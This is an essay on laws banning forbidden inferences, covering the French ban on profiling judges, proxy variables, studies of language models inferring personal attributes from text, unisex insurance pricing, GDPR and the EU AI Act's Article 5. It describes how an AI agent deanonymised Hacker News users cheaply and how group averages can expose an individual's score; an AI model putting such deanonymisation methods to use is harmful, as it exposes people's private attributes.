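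Zambrano also concluded that what a model learns about one judge does not carry over to others. On average it carries over poorly, but there are many exceptions. For seven of the thirteen judges, at least one random forest trained on a different judge did better than the judge's own. In the most striking case, the other judge's model scored 92.14% and the judge's own 84.68%. With test sets of 62 to 165 rulings and twelve other models compared with each judge's own, chance would produce some results like this. Chance differences of this size could also account for part of the advantage where a judge's own model did better.

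### Brothers and sisters

A more serious problem is that siblings' rulings may have been split between the training and test data. Each child gets a separate ruling, and the judge with the record score decided 154 cases that produced 311 rulings, or about two per case. Siblings have the same parents, so almost all the facts in their rulings are identical, and courts usually keep siblings together. Zambrano set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing and describes no step to keep siblings in the same set.

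If he drew the rulings at random, and a child in the test data had one sibling, there was about an 80% chance that the sibling was in the training data. For a child with two siblings, the chance that at least one was there was about 96%. The model could then get the answer right by recognising the family, without learning anything about the judge.

This error would probably help Durand's own model more than the pooled one. The pooled model was trained on other judges' cases, so its training data included no siblings of the children in Durand's test rulings, whereas the training data for Durand's own model probably did. The leak would therefore widen the gap that is supposed to measure the judge's influence. The published scores don't show how much of the five-point gap it explains. Repeating the experiment with each family's cases kept entirely in either the training set or the test set would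 settle this, and would take very little work.

The study's design also cannot separate the effect of a judge from that of his court. A model trained on Durand's decisions also learns from the families, lawyers and housing market of his region. A company that analyses courts might therefore get much of the same advantage from a model of his whole court, without using his identity. Zambrano did not train models on whole courts, so his study does not show how much of the advantage would remain.

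Knowing the judge also improved predictions much less than knowing what the parents wanted. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's stated preference from the data, the pooled random forest's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%, and two of the single-judge models lost 30 points. A company that complies with the ban can still use all of this information. In custody cases at least, it gives up a few points of accuracy and keeps a product that it can sell openly, which helps to explain why companies have obeyed. The trade-off could be very different in asylum cases, where judges may differ from one another much more.

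### Can the coded judges be identified?

Zambrano obtained the rulings through his university's subscription to JURICA, a database of appeal decisions. He first replaced every name with a seven-letter word from a French dictionary. He then extracted each ruling's outcome and linked it to the code word by file name, so that no file ever contained a judge's real name next to an outcome.

This procedure protects the judges' identities less well from readers than from whoever handles the files. For each code word, Zambrano published the city of the court, the first and last years of the rulings, the number of cases and the share of children who went to the mother, the father or both. Those shares are a small profile of how the judge rules. At a court where one presiding judge made nine-tenths of the custody rulings, a local family lawyer could probably identify the judge from memory. At a large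 court with many presiding judges, the city and years are less revealing, although the number of cases narrows the choice.

EU data protection law treats coded data as personal as long as someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Some of these profiles probably meet that test. That alone does not prove that Zambrano committed the French offence, because a prosecutor would also have to show that a city and a range of years count as "identity data", which no known decision has established, and answer the evidence of how hard he tried to comply.

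He could remove most of the risk by leaving out the city and the years, since none of his conclusions depends on a reader knowing them. The underlying data, which he says he will release, need more attention because he asked the language model for each ruling's court, date and case number. Anyone with access to the original ruling could use those details to look up the judge, so the published files would have to omit all three.

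### From banning the inference to hiding the names

Ludet's group faced the same problem with the whole archive. By July 2025 the Cour de cassation's public website held about 1.3 million rulings, and it was eventually due to add nearly two million a year. The courts had removed the parties' names, but Ludet's group warned that a reader could often recover them by combining the place, the date and any unusual facts with newspaper reports and social media. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make this cross-checking easy for people with no technical skill. The group added that freely available software can detect writing habits that might identify someone. It reported no test of how often these methods succeed.

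The group proposed, almost unanimously, to stop publishing the names of judges and court clerks altogether. The 2017 mission could not agree on any recommendation about judges' names. Several people told the group they had changed their minds since then because of growing threats against judges, advances in AI and the behaviour of social media users. The national bar council did not want judges' names hidden, but insisted that if they were, lawyers' names should be hidden too. The group accepted this condition.

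The group admitted that it had little evidence of harm. Most threats against judges come during a trial, before the ruling reaches the archive. The hearings found only one proven case of harassment resulting directly from the archive, a confrontation between a judge and other holidaymakers. The group described its reasoning as precautionary. One case is a weak basis for withholding information from everyone, although the danger may be greater than it suggests because judges may not report such incidents.

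Ludet's group also argued that publishing the names now had hardly any legitimate benefit to weigh against the risks. In 2017, supporters of publication could say that the names would help people understand and predict the case law, but since 2019 it has been a crime to use them for that purpose. In effect, parliament banned the main use of the names, and the group then cited the lack of uses as a reason to remove them. The argument works for companies, which had confirmed that they do nothing with the names, but less well for a litigant who suspects bias or a reporter who wants to know which judge released a defendant. The group answered that such people can attend the hearing or ask for a copy of the ruling, but they would need to know in advance which ruling to ask for.

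The group's diagnosis also gives some reason to doubt its remedy. If software can recognise people from their style and from details of the case, it may also recognise judges whose names are missing. A judge who writes 300 rulings in the same court leaves a large sample of prose. Hiding names would stop a casual search, which is how the group thought profiling usually begins, but it would hinder a determined analyst less.

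Court registries give outsiders copies of rulings on request, and these copies normally include names. The group pointed out that anyone could also get around the proposed protection by requesting a copy, and wanted copies to have the same redactions. People with a legitimate reason could still obtain a complete copy, but wanting to reuse the data would not count as a legitimate reason.

The group proposed licensed feeds for companies and researchers that need more than the public version. A publisher would sign an agreement with the Cour de cassation, pay for the service and receive rulings with some or all of the redactions removed. The agreement would state how the publisher could use the data and with whom it could share them. France had a similar system before 2016, under which the court could check how subscribers used its databases and could cancel their contracts.

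Licensing has a practical advantage over the criminal ban. Anyone can download the public archive, so the authorities don't know whom to watch. Licensing gives them a list of names, and each company on it has a licence it would not want to lose. Cancelling a contract is also much easier than proving a crime. But the court still can't see what happens on a subscriber's computers unless the contract provides for audits and somebody carries them out. The group evidently did not expect licences to replace the offence, because its draft of the new law kept the ban on profiling and its penalties.

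### The 2026 bill

The government took up the idea in Article 10 of a bill on criminal justice. The article would anonymise legal professionals in published rulings and bring the rules on copies into line, according to the introduction to the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes*. According to an amendment later tabled in the Assemblée nationale to put lawyers back in the article, the senators had removed them on the grounds that lawyers' position was not comparable to that of judges and that some of the profession's representatives had reservations.

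The bill also met opposition in the lower house for other reasons, including a plan for plea bargaining in serious criminal cases. The law committee rejected the whole text by 18 votes to 16 on 10 June 2026, as LCP reported, and the full house was to debate it from 30 June. By then, deputies from several parties had tabled amendments to delete Article 10, and the house adopted them.

In *Amendement n° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued that hiding the names would create unequal access to information. Well-resourced private companies could keep building their own databases or reconstruct what was missing, while citizens, independent researchers and ordinary lawyers could not. Houlié similarly feared that private interests would capture court data, and added that lawyers need full, free and secure access to rulings to defend their clients.

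The argument about rebuilding is plausible, though it applies to fewer companies than one might expect. Every law firm receives complete rulings in its own cases. Suppose Judge Durand makes 300 custody rulings and a firm acts in 5% of them, or 15. If he grants 30% of requests overall, his rate in those 15 rulings could easily be 20 points too high or too low by chance, so one firm alone cannot build much of a profile. A publisher that collected rulings from ten such firms would have 150, and the margin of error would shrink to about 7 points. An insurer that appears before the same courts every week could build a similar profile from its own cases.

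Some companies would also start with an advantage, because the existing archive allows automatic downloads and nobody can take back the copies. Those copies would become less useful as judges moved or retired, but a company could update them from its clients' files. A doctoral student who started after the names were removed would have neither the copies nor the client files. K/Bidi and her colleagues were right that the burden would fall mainly on people with few resources. But the companies best placed to rebuild the data are established French businesses, which have so far obeyed the ban on profiling. A rebuilt database of names would be of little use to them unless they were prepared to break the ban.

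The bill became Law 2026-651 of 23 July 2026, according to *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026), a timetable from the ministry's criminal affairs department, the Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces. The Assemblée's vote alone does not establish that judges' names remain in the archive, because the Sénat had voted for the opposite and the two chambers can resolve such a disagreement after their separate votes. Anyone who plans to reuse the names should therefore check article L. 111-13 of the code of judicial organisation as it stands after 23 July.

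## How a forbidden inference is rebuilt from permitted data

A court archive without judges' names still contains the place, date and facts of each ruling, which in a small court can be enough to identify the judge. Other inference bans have the same problem. An insurer that may not ask a driver's sex can ask about the car, and a campaign that has no list of party members can read what people write about religion or health. Such data are *proxies*, permitted data that correlate with forbidden data and can be used in their place.

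### Why deleting an attribute leaves the information behind

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *A* be a forbidden attribute and *X* everything an analyst may still use. Then

I(*A*; *X*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *X*),

where H(*A*) is the uncertainty about *A* at the outset and H(*A* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the analyst knows *X*. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

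The mutual information between an attribute *A* and the permitted data *X* is zero only if the two are statistically independent, meaning that the attribute is equally common whatever the value of *X*. Otherwise it is positive, and some predictor that uses *X* does better than guessing from the attribute's overall frequency. Deleting the column that records *A* leaves *X* unchanged, so the mutual information stays the same. Lowering it requires deleting or blurring parts of *X* as well, and people usually need those parts for lawful purposes.

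Data can reveal information about an attribute without making guesses about individuals more accurate. Suppose 10% of people have the attribute, and 60% of them subscribe to a certain magazine, against 20% of everyone else. Knowing who subscribes lowers the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.42. A subscriber has only a 25% chance of having the attribute, so the best guess about any one person is still "no", which is right 90% of the time with or without the subscription data. But someone who writes only to subscribers will reach 60% of the people with the attribute by contacting 24% of the population. A regulator who looked for leaks by counting correct guesses would not detect this one.

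### Five weak signals

Several weak signals together can be strong. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each new signal multiplies the odds by the number of times likelier it is in people who have the attribute. If a person shows five independent signals, each three times likelier when the attribute is present, the odds become

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27,

or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The probability climbs from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and finally 96%, although no single signal would have persuaded anyone.

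If each signal is as common as the magazine, only about 8% of people with the attribute show all five, as do about one in 3,000 of those without it. Requiring at least four of the five could be good enough for an advertiser, though not for a census office. It finds a third of the people with the attribute, and about 85% of the people it identifies have it.

The 96% also depends on the signals being independent, both among people who have the attribute and among people who don't. A golf magazine, a golf club membership and a receipt for golf shoes are nearly the same evidence. If all five signals always occur together, the last four add nothing and the probability stays at 25%. If they overlap only partly, each signal after the first might be 1.5 times as likely among people who have the attribute as among those who don't, given the signals already seen. The odds are then (1/9) × 3 × 1.5⁴,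 or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. An analyst who overlooks this correlation will report 96% and be wrong more than a third of the time.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

To learn which signals reveal an attribute, an analyst used to need a sample of people whose attribute was already known. Language models pick up many of these associations in general training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first broad test of this. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled each profile by hand for eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They gave nine language models only the comments. The best, GPT-4, agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In one illustration, a writer complains of waiting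 at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

The score measures agreement with human labellers, because the labels were human inferences. The labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the harder cases, so the study cannot show that GPT-4 was better than they were. The labelling took about 112 hours, and Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much and took 1/240 of the time. They had also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details, so an average user's details are probably harder to infer.

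The paper's most useful result for a legislator is that GPT-4 could often infer location even from anonymised comments. After a commercial anonymiser had removed every place, date, age and organisation it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Anonymising cut accuracy from 85% to 44% for attributes the labellers had found very easy to spot, but only from 78% to 64% for those that had required some reasoning.

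More recent work also shows weak signals adding up, much as in the Bayesian example. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether writers were Republicans or Democrats, using posts on subjects other than politics. On Reddit, its F1 score for a single text was 0.606, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers combined each user's texts and counted only those on which the model was most confident. If the model's mistakes were independent, a simple majority vote over 15 such texts would do as well. The users had about 23 texts each, including political ones, so their texts probably repeat one another to some extent.

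Lee and colleagues chose Reddit users who were popular in a partisan forum, which may have made them easier to classify. On Debate.org, where users had declared their party, the corresponding score was only 0.685. Older machine-learning classifiers, which need labelled examples, were not far behind GPT-4o on single texts. The best scored 0.612 on Debate.org, against GPT-4o's 0.647 for all subjects together. Five people who read samples of the Reddit users' comments were right 85% of the time on average, but this is only a rough comparison because they were checking the labels and didn't necessarily read the same texts as the model.

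Single posts can reveal very little. In a supplementary test in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed authors' race correctly 79% of the time, the same score as always answering "White". It did modestly better than always guessing the most common answer on gender, but no better on six other attributes. This fits the other studies, since one post is a weak signal. The posts may still have contained information, just as the magazine was informative without improving the best guess. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused to answer for between 76% and 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. In 2023, no company's models refused more than 10.7% of the requests from Staab and colleagues. But a model that refuses a plain request may still be able to make the inference.

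The largest change is in cost. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own CV are easier to find than people who are hiding. They also point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but would need hours rather than minutes. A law that relied on the cost of hiring an investigator to protect most people has lost much of its effect, even if the models find nothing that a person would miss.

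### Insurance after Test-Achats

The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex shows what companies do when they can no longer use a useful attribute. A 2004 directive prohibited the practice in general but allowed exceptions. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the exceptions together with two men who, according to the commentary *Injustice by Generalization*, paid more for life insurance than women of the same age. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for them in March 2011, and from 21 December 2012 insurers could no longer set prices by sex.

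*'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013), by the economics consultancy Oxera, compares car insurance quotes from Germany, Italy and the UK just before and just after the deadline. Young women's premiums rose in all three countries, and most of the new prices lay between the old male and female ones. The quotes covered only one typical customer and car. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported wider British data from a price comparison site. Women aged 17 to 19 paid £231 (22.1%) more on average, while men of that age paid £184 (11.2%) less. These figures imply that the gap between them shrank from about £600 to about £180 within a month. Young men still paid more, even though the new prices took no account of sex.

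The gap across all ages appears to have widened over the following years. The motoring site WhichCar reports that British men paid £27 a year more than women before the ruling and £101 more within five years, and attributes this to insurers examining occupations and vehicles more closely. That is plausible, but two averages cannot confirm it, since men may have started to drive more, or claims for the cars men prefer may have become more expensive.

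Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, tried to isolate the proxy effect using a German insurer's contracts from 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. They also drove more powerful cars, averaging 78 kilowatts against 59. When the researchers removed sex from the pricing formula and re-estimated it, factors such as engine power captured part of the effect of sex, and young women would still have paid significantly less than they would without proxies. For most other drivers the proxy effect was negligible. The unisex prices are modelled because the data predate the ban.

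The formula that left out sex fitted the insurer's actual prices almost as well as the full formula did, with a correlation of 0.836 instead of 0.838. This is weak evidence that proxies made up for the missing variable, because men and women between the ages of 26 and 65 had paid roughly the same anyway, and the young drivers for whom sex mattered made up a small part of the sample.

Whether the law allows insurers to use a proxy depends on why it predicts claims. European Commission guidelines, quoted by Aseervatham and colleagues, allow factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". The law firm Pinsent Masons advised that an insurer could not use shoe size, which would merely be a substitute for sex, and that charging builders more might be indirect discrimination because most builders are men. This test excludes shoe size and allows engine power, which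 is a real risk factor. But after the ban, the charge for engine power also includes part of what insurers used to charge for being male, and a rule that approves or rejects whole factors can't remove that extra amount.

Some insurers found that measuring driving directly worked better than using a proxy. Oxera described the growing British use of telematics, black boxes that record how, when and where a person drives. Young drivers of either sex could now earn a discount by proving that they were careful. But an insurer that can no longer use its customers' sex instead collects a detailed record of their movements.

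### Treating inferred facts as sensitive data

One legal answer is to protect the inference as strictly as the fact. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned declarations of interests by the heads of publicly funded bodies, which Lithuania published online with the names of their spouses and partners. The CJEU held that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data, even if no single entry is sensitive in itself.

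The case was easy. A couple's first names together usually reveal their sexual orientation with near certainty, though either name alone reveals almost nothing about it. Under a law that applied to each name separately, both would have been allowed, so the court was right to consider what a reader could infer from the two together.

The ruling is hard to limit when the evidence is weaker, because the court set no minimum strength for the deduction. If any statistical dependence is enough, most forum posts are sensitive data, since Lee and colleagues could infer party leanings from discussions of science and health. If the law required a probability of, say, 90%, a company in the Bayesian example could hold any three signals freely but would need an exception for a fourth. Which data counted as sensitive would also change whenever someone released a better model. Inside Privacy's *Special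 category data by inference* described the court's reading as very broad.

It is also too narrow for many purposes. The GDPR's list omits sex, age and income, so the ruling would not have affected the insurers. The list also omits most of the attributes in Staab and colleagues' test.

Relying on consent is also a problem because people are poor at foreseeing what can be inferred from their data. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from which a model could infer one of eight attributes. Participants did only a little better than chance at identifying the attribute. When told the answer and asked to rewrite the text, they blocked the inference in 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, probably because it changes the words but leaves the clue. The texts were synthetic, but real messages are unlikely to be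 easier to judge.

The ruling survived one attempt to change the rules around it in November 2025, when the European Commission dropped a draft change to the scope of sensitive data from its proposed GDPR amendments (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). But the proposal kept an exception that would let sensitive data stay in an AI system if removing them took disproportionate effort. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken protection for inferred facts as well as stated ones.

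### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, before the Lithuanian ruling, the Oxford scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a different approach in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that European law gives people some control over the data a company collects but very little over the conclusions it draws. They thought protection should not depend on whether the input data were sensitive, since harmless data can support damaging conclusions.

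The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using such an inference at scale, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are reliable. It would also have to disclose how far it relied on proxies for sensitive attributes. The person concerned could then contest the result. Germany once had similar rules, which required credit scores to use sound statistical methods and forbade scores based only on an address.

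The right would work reasonably well against an insurer that uses engine power to set prices. The insurer would have to show that engine power is relevant to claims and that its method is reliable, and disclose how far it relied on engine power as a proxy for sex. A customer who found the charge unreasonable could then contest it. The right helps less against correct inferences. Someone whose politics a company has guessed from their posts about science is worse off if the guess is accurate, so a duty to prove reliability encourages the more harmful guesses. Only the duty to show that the inference is acceptable would protect them, and companies, customers and judges could disagree indefinitely about what is acceptable.

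Wachter and Mittelstadt deliberately kept the remedy mild, because they wanted to leave companies free to make their own judgements and expected conflicts with trade secrets. A customer who contests a prediction that she will default on a loan can supply more information, but the lender may keep its view. The right also assumes that a company will file a justification for its inference, which a stalker using a chatbot would not do.

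### Requiring results that do not depend on the attribute

A stricter law could ignore the data and the method, and require that the results be statistically independent of the attribute. For example, the mutual information between a driver's sex and premium would have to be zero. This would make premiums less accurate. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men and women. A driver's expected claims are €300 a year, plus €100 for a man and €200 for a powerful car. Powerful cars are driven by 60% of the men and 20% of the women. The last column below gives the average difference between a driver's premium and expected claims.

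| Pricing rule | Powerful car | Small car | Extra paid by the average man | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use sex and car | €600 (man), €500 (woman) | €400 (man), €300 (woman) | €180 | €0 |
| Drop sex | €575 | €333 | €97 | €42 |
| Drop sex and its proxy effect | €550 | €350 | €80 | €50 |
| Make premiums independent of sex | €430 | €430 | €0 | €116 |

When the insurer drops sex from the formula, the price difference between the cars grows from €200 to €242, because drivers of powerful cars are mostly men. The extra €42 is the proxy effect. The insurer can remove it with a method that Aseervatham and colleagues took from the economists Pope and Sydnor. It first estimates the formula with sex included, so that the car's effect on the price reflects only the car's own risk, and then charges everyone the average of the male and female rates. This loses a little accuracy, and the insurer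 has to know its customers' sex to apply the method. A regulator would also need that information to check the result.

The average man still pays €80 more under this method, because men more often drive powerful cars. Requiring prices to be independent of sex removes that difference too. If the insurer may use only the car to set prices, any price that varies with the car will differ between the sexes, so everyone has to pay €430. This more than doubles the average error. Women with small cars pay €130 more than their expected claims, and men with powerful cars pay €170 less than theirs.

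With more factors to choose from, the insurer could keep those unrelated to sex, and the loss would be smaller. There would be no loss if men and women had the same risks. The loss is large only where the attribute, or something closely tied to it, predicts the outcome. Oxera warned that when premiums ignore risk, low-risk customers may leave and others may have less reason to be careful. But it noted that every European country accepts some of this in health insurance, where the healthy help to pay for the sick.

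## How regulators detect and prove a banned inference

It is much harder to find out whether an employer scores job applicants' moods than to check an insurer's prices, because anyone can ask for a quote but applicants never see their scores. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several hidden inferences like this, and authorities in 27 countries now have to find out who is making them.

### What Article 5 forbids

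Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system to infer a person's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, does not limit the kind of data used. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) interpret the ban more narrowly. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission takes the ban to cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and to apply during recruitment and probation. On this reading, the ban covers software that detects anger in a worker's voice but not software that detects it in the wording of the worker's emails. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's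 Court of Justice can settle the point.

Regulators also have to decide what an emotion is. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, counts joy, sorrow and embarrassment as emotions but not tiredness or pain. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes webcams that track call-centre workers' anger and software that monitors students' attention among its examples of banned systems. A camera that detects a student's eyes closing could be measuring either attention or tiredness, and its maker will say it measures tiredness to avoid the ban.

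Article 5(1)(g) applies everywhere, not only at work. It forbids systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The German regulator's example is a social media platform that sorts people by their assumed sexual orientation. The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The list omits age, sex and health, and the ban does not cover text. A company breaks the ban if it guesses users' politics from their profile photographs, but not if it guesses from their posts about science, as Lee and colleagues did.

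Article 5(1)(d) forbids systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Commission also excludes predictions about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban. The ban's weak point is the word "solely". A police force that predicts burglary from a man's age, address and debts clearly breaks the ban. If the force adds one verified fact, such as stolen goods found in his car, but the software gives that fact almost no weight, it is much less clear whether the force breaks the ban. An inspector would have to measure how much the fact contributed, and the Act sets no minimum.

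The bans do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

### Dates, fines and enforcers

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce them, and the Act's rules on national fines began to apply on the same day. Many states were late. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, counted eight national contact points out of 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* treats 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. For a year and a half, then, the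 bans were law in countries where there was often nobody to complain to. (A further ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.)

Several bodies enforce the EU's bans. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and national authorities supervise the rest. Some countries divide their share among several authorities. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* explains that in Denmark the digital agency enforces the ban on inferring emotions, while the data protection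 authority enforces the bans on biometric sorting and crime prediction. If a Danish employer asks a chatbot to judge an applicant's mood and religion from a photograph, both Danish authorities and the AI Office may each have jurisdiction. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* seems right to call the arrangement "highly fragmented and decentralized".

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of 2 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 140 million. Small businesses face the lower of the two figures, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A start-up with sales of 1 million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 70,000 euros. If its chance of punishment were 1%, as in the earlier illustration, the expected fine would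 be 700 euros. Such a company has more to fear from an order to correct or withdraw the product, generally within 15 working days.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone for a banned inference under Article 5. Some websites describe fines by the Commission in February 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have announced any, and the date is hard to reconcile with when it says enforcement began.

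Denmark has gone furthest in looking for breaches. In September 2026, its digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, in telemarketing and other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). These inspections may not have concerned emotion inference, because the agency also enforces the bans on manipulation, which are just as relevant to telemarketers. A 2024 draft law put before the Danish parliament said that authorities may publish their decisions on banned practices. Such a rule permits publication but does not require it, so a case could end without the public hearing of it.

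The fullest account of an investigation comes from Italy, although the authority there used data protection law. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) concerns Myndoor, a small company near Milan that sells employers a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. If workers choose to switch it on, an AI model reads their messages and gives them an estimate of their stress and some advice. Employers could also request a weekly report on their staff's average stress if at least ten workers used the plug-in.

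The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened the case after press reports that many public bodies were using the plug-in. Its inspectors visited Myndoor on 3 and 4 June 2025. The company told them that the public body named as a customer had not bought the plug-in, and later said that only one company had received a report on its staff. The Garante found no evidence that this company could have identified the workers whose messages went into the average. It concluded that the evidence did not prove a breach and imposed no fine. Eleven months after the visit, it issued a warning instead, because a future customer, especially a small one, might be able to identify its workers.

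It is reasonable to fear that group averages will reveal an individual worker's stress score. Suppose eleven workers have an average score of 52. One of them switches the plug-in off, and the other ten, whose scores have not changed, average 50. An employer who knows who switched it off can calculate that worker's score as 11 × 52 − 10 × 50 = 72.

The Garante also cited Article 5(1)(f) and concluded that employers must not receive information that AI has inferred about their staff. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) described the decision as one of the first in Europe to invoke both the AI Act and data protection law. But on the Commission's reading, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it would not cover Myndoor's model, which analyses the text of messages. Myndoor could also have claimed the medical exception,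 since its privacy notice listed preventive medicine and diagnosis as purposes. The Garante avoided both problems by using data protection law. It may have had to rely on that law, because in July 2026 it was still being consulted on a draft decree about the powers of Italy's AI authorities (Garante Privacy, 2026).

### Advertisements, complaints and code

The easiest place to look for a breach is the seller's website. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever its maker specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the maker claims in a brochure that the system can find enthusiastic candidates from their facial expressions, the regulator has good evidence of its purpose without examining the software. The maker might answer that the product never really worked. The French ban on profiling judges rules out that defence with the words "real or supposed",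 which Article 5(1)(f) lacks. A regulator would probably still reject the defence under Article 5(1)(f), since the Danish leaflet gives the unreliability of such systems as a reason for the ban.

Advertising stops being useful as evidence once sellers learn which claims to avoid. A seller can quickly change "enthusiasm" to "communication style" without changing the software. Old brochures and archived web pages can show that only the label changed, but no such material exists for a tool that an employer built for its own use.

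Complaints can alert regulators to tools that nobody advertises. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not it affected them. A rejected applicant usually knows only that they were rejected. A recruiter who saw a column headed "positivity" knows more, and an engineer may have the emails in which a manager asked for it. Such insiders can establish what a company knew and wanted, which is very hard to learn from outside, but they are few and they risk their jobs by complaining. They also can't report an inference they don't know about, and a model trained to imitate past hiring decisions may have come to rely on signs of emotion without anyone asking for it.

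Regulators can look for a banned inference by inspecting a company's systems on site. The Danish draft law allowed inspectors to enter premises and carry out technical examinations, with help from independent experts and, if necessary, the police. If the software stores a number called "anger" for each applicant, that number is proof of the inference. Inspectors can then use logs to find out which employees looked at it and whether it affected an invitation, which helps establish who was responsible.

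A neural network may have no such number. It turns a video into thousands of unnamed internal values, and then into one score. An expert can train a small second model to read emotions from those internal values. If it succeeds, the information is there, but that alone proves little, because almost any network that processes faces will retain something about their expressions. To test whether the score depends on that information, the expert then has to alter the values that carry it and see whether the score changes. Even a clear change leaves room for argument about whether those values represent emotion or just the shape of a mouth.

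Inspection has more ordinary weaknesses too. A company may keep no logs, or delete them after a month. It may have updated the model since the applicant complained. In the Myndoor case the inspectors had legal powers and went to the company's premises, and much of the decision still rests on what the company told them. (False statements to the Garante can be a crime in Italy, which gives them somewhat more weight.)

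### Testing a hiring tool from outside

Suppose an employer asks applicants for a short video answer, and a regulator suspects that the tool that selects interviewees scores their emotions. The regulator hires actors to record the same answers with a smile and with a neutral face. It then submits two groups of applications with equivalent CVs that differ, as far as possible, only in facial expression.

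The number of applications depends on how large a difference the regulator wants to be able to detect. Let *p*₁ be the invitation rate for smiling applicants and *p*₂ the rate for neutral ones. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when expression makes no difference. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. With rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives

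*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The regulator would therefore send about 860 applications and expect some 43 invitations in one group and 21 or 22 in the other. Smaller differences take many more applications to detect. If the rates were 10% and 8%, each group would need about 3,200.

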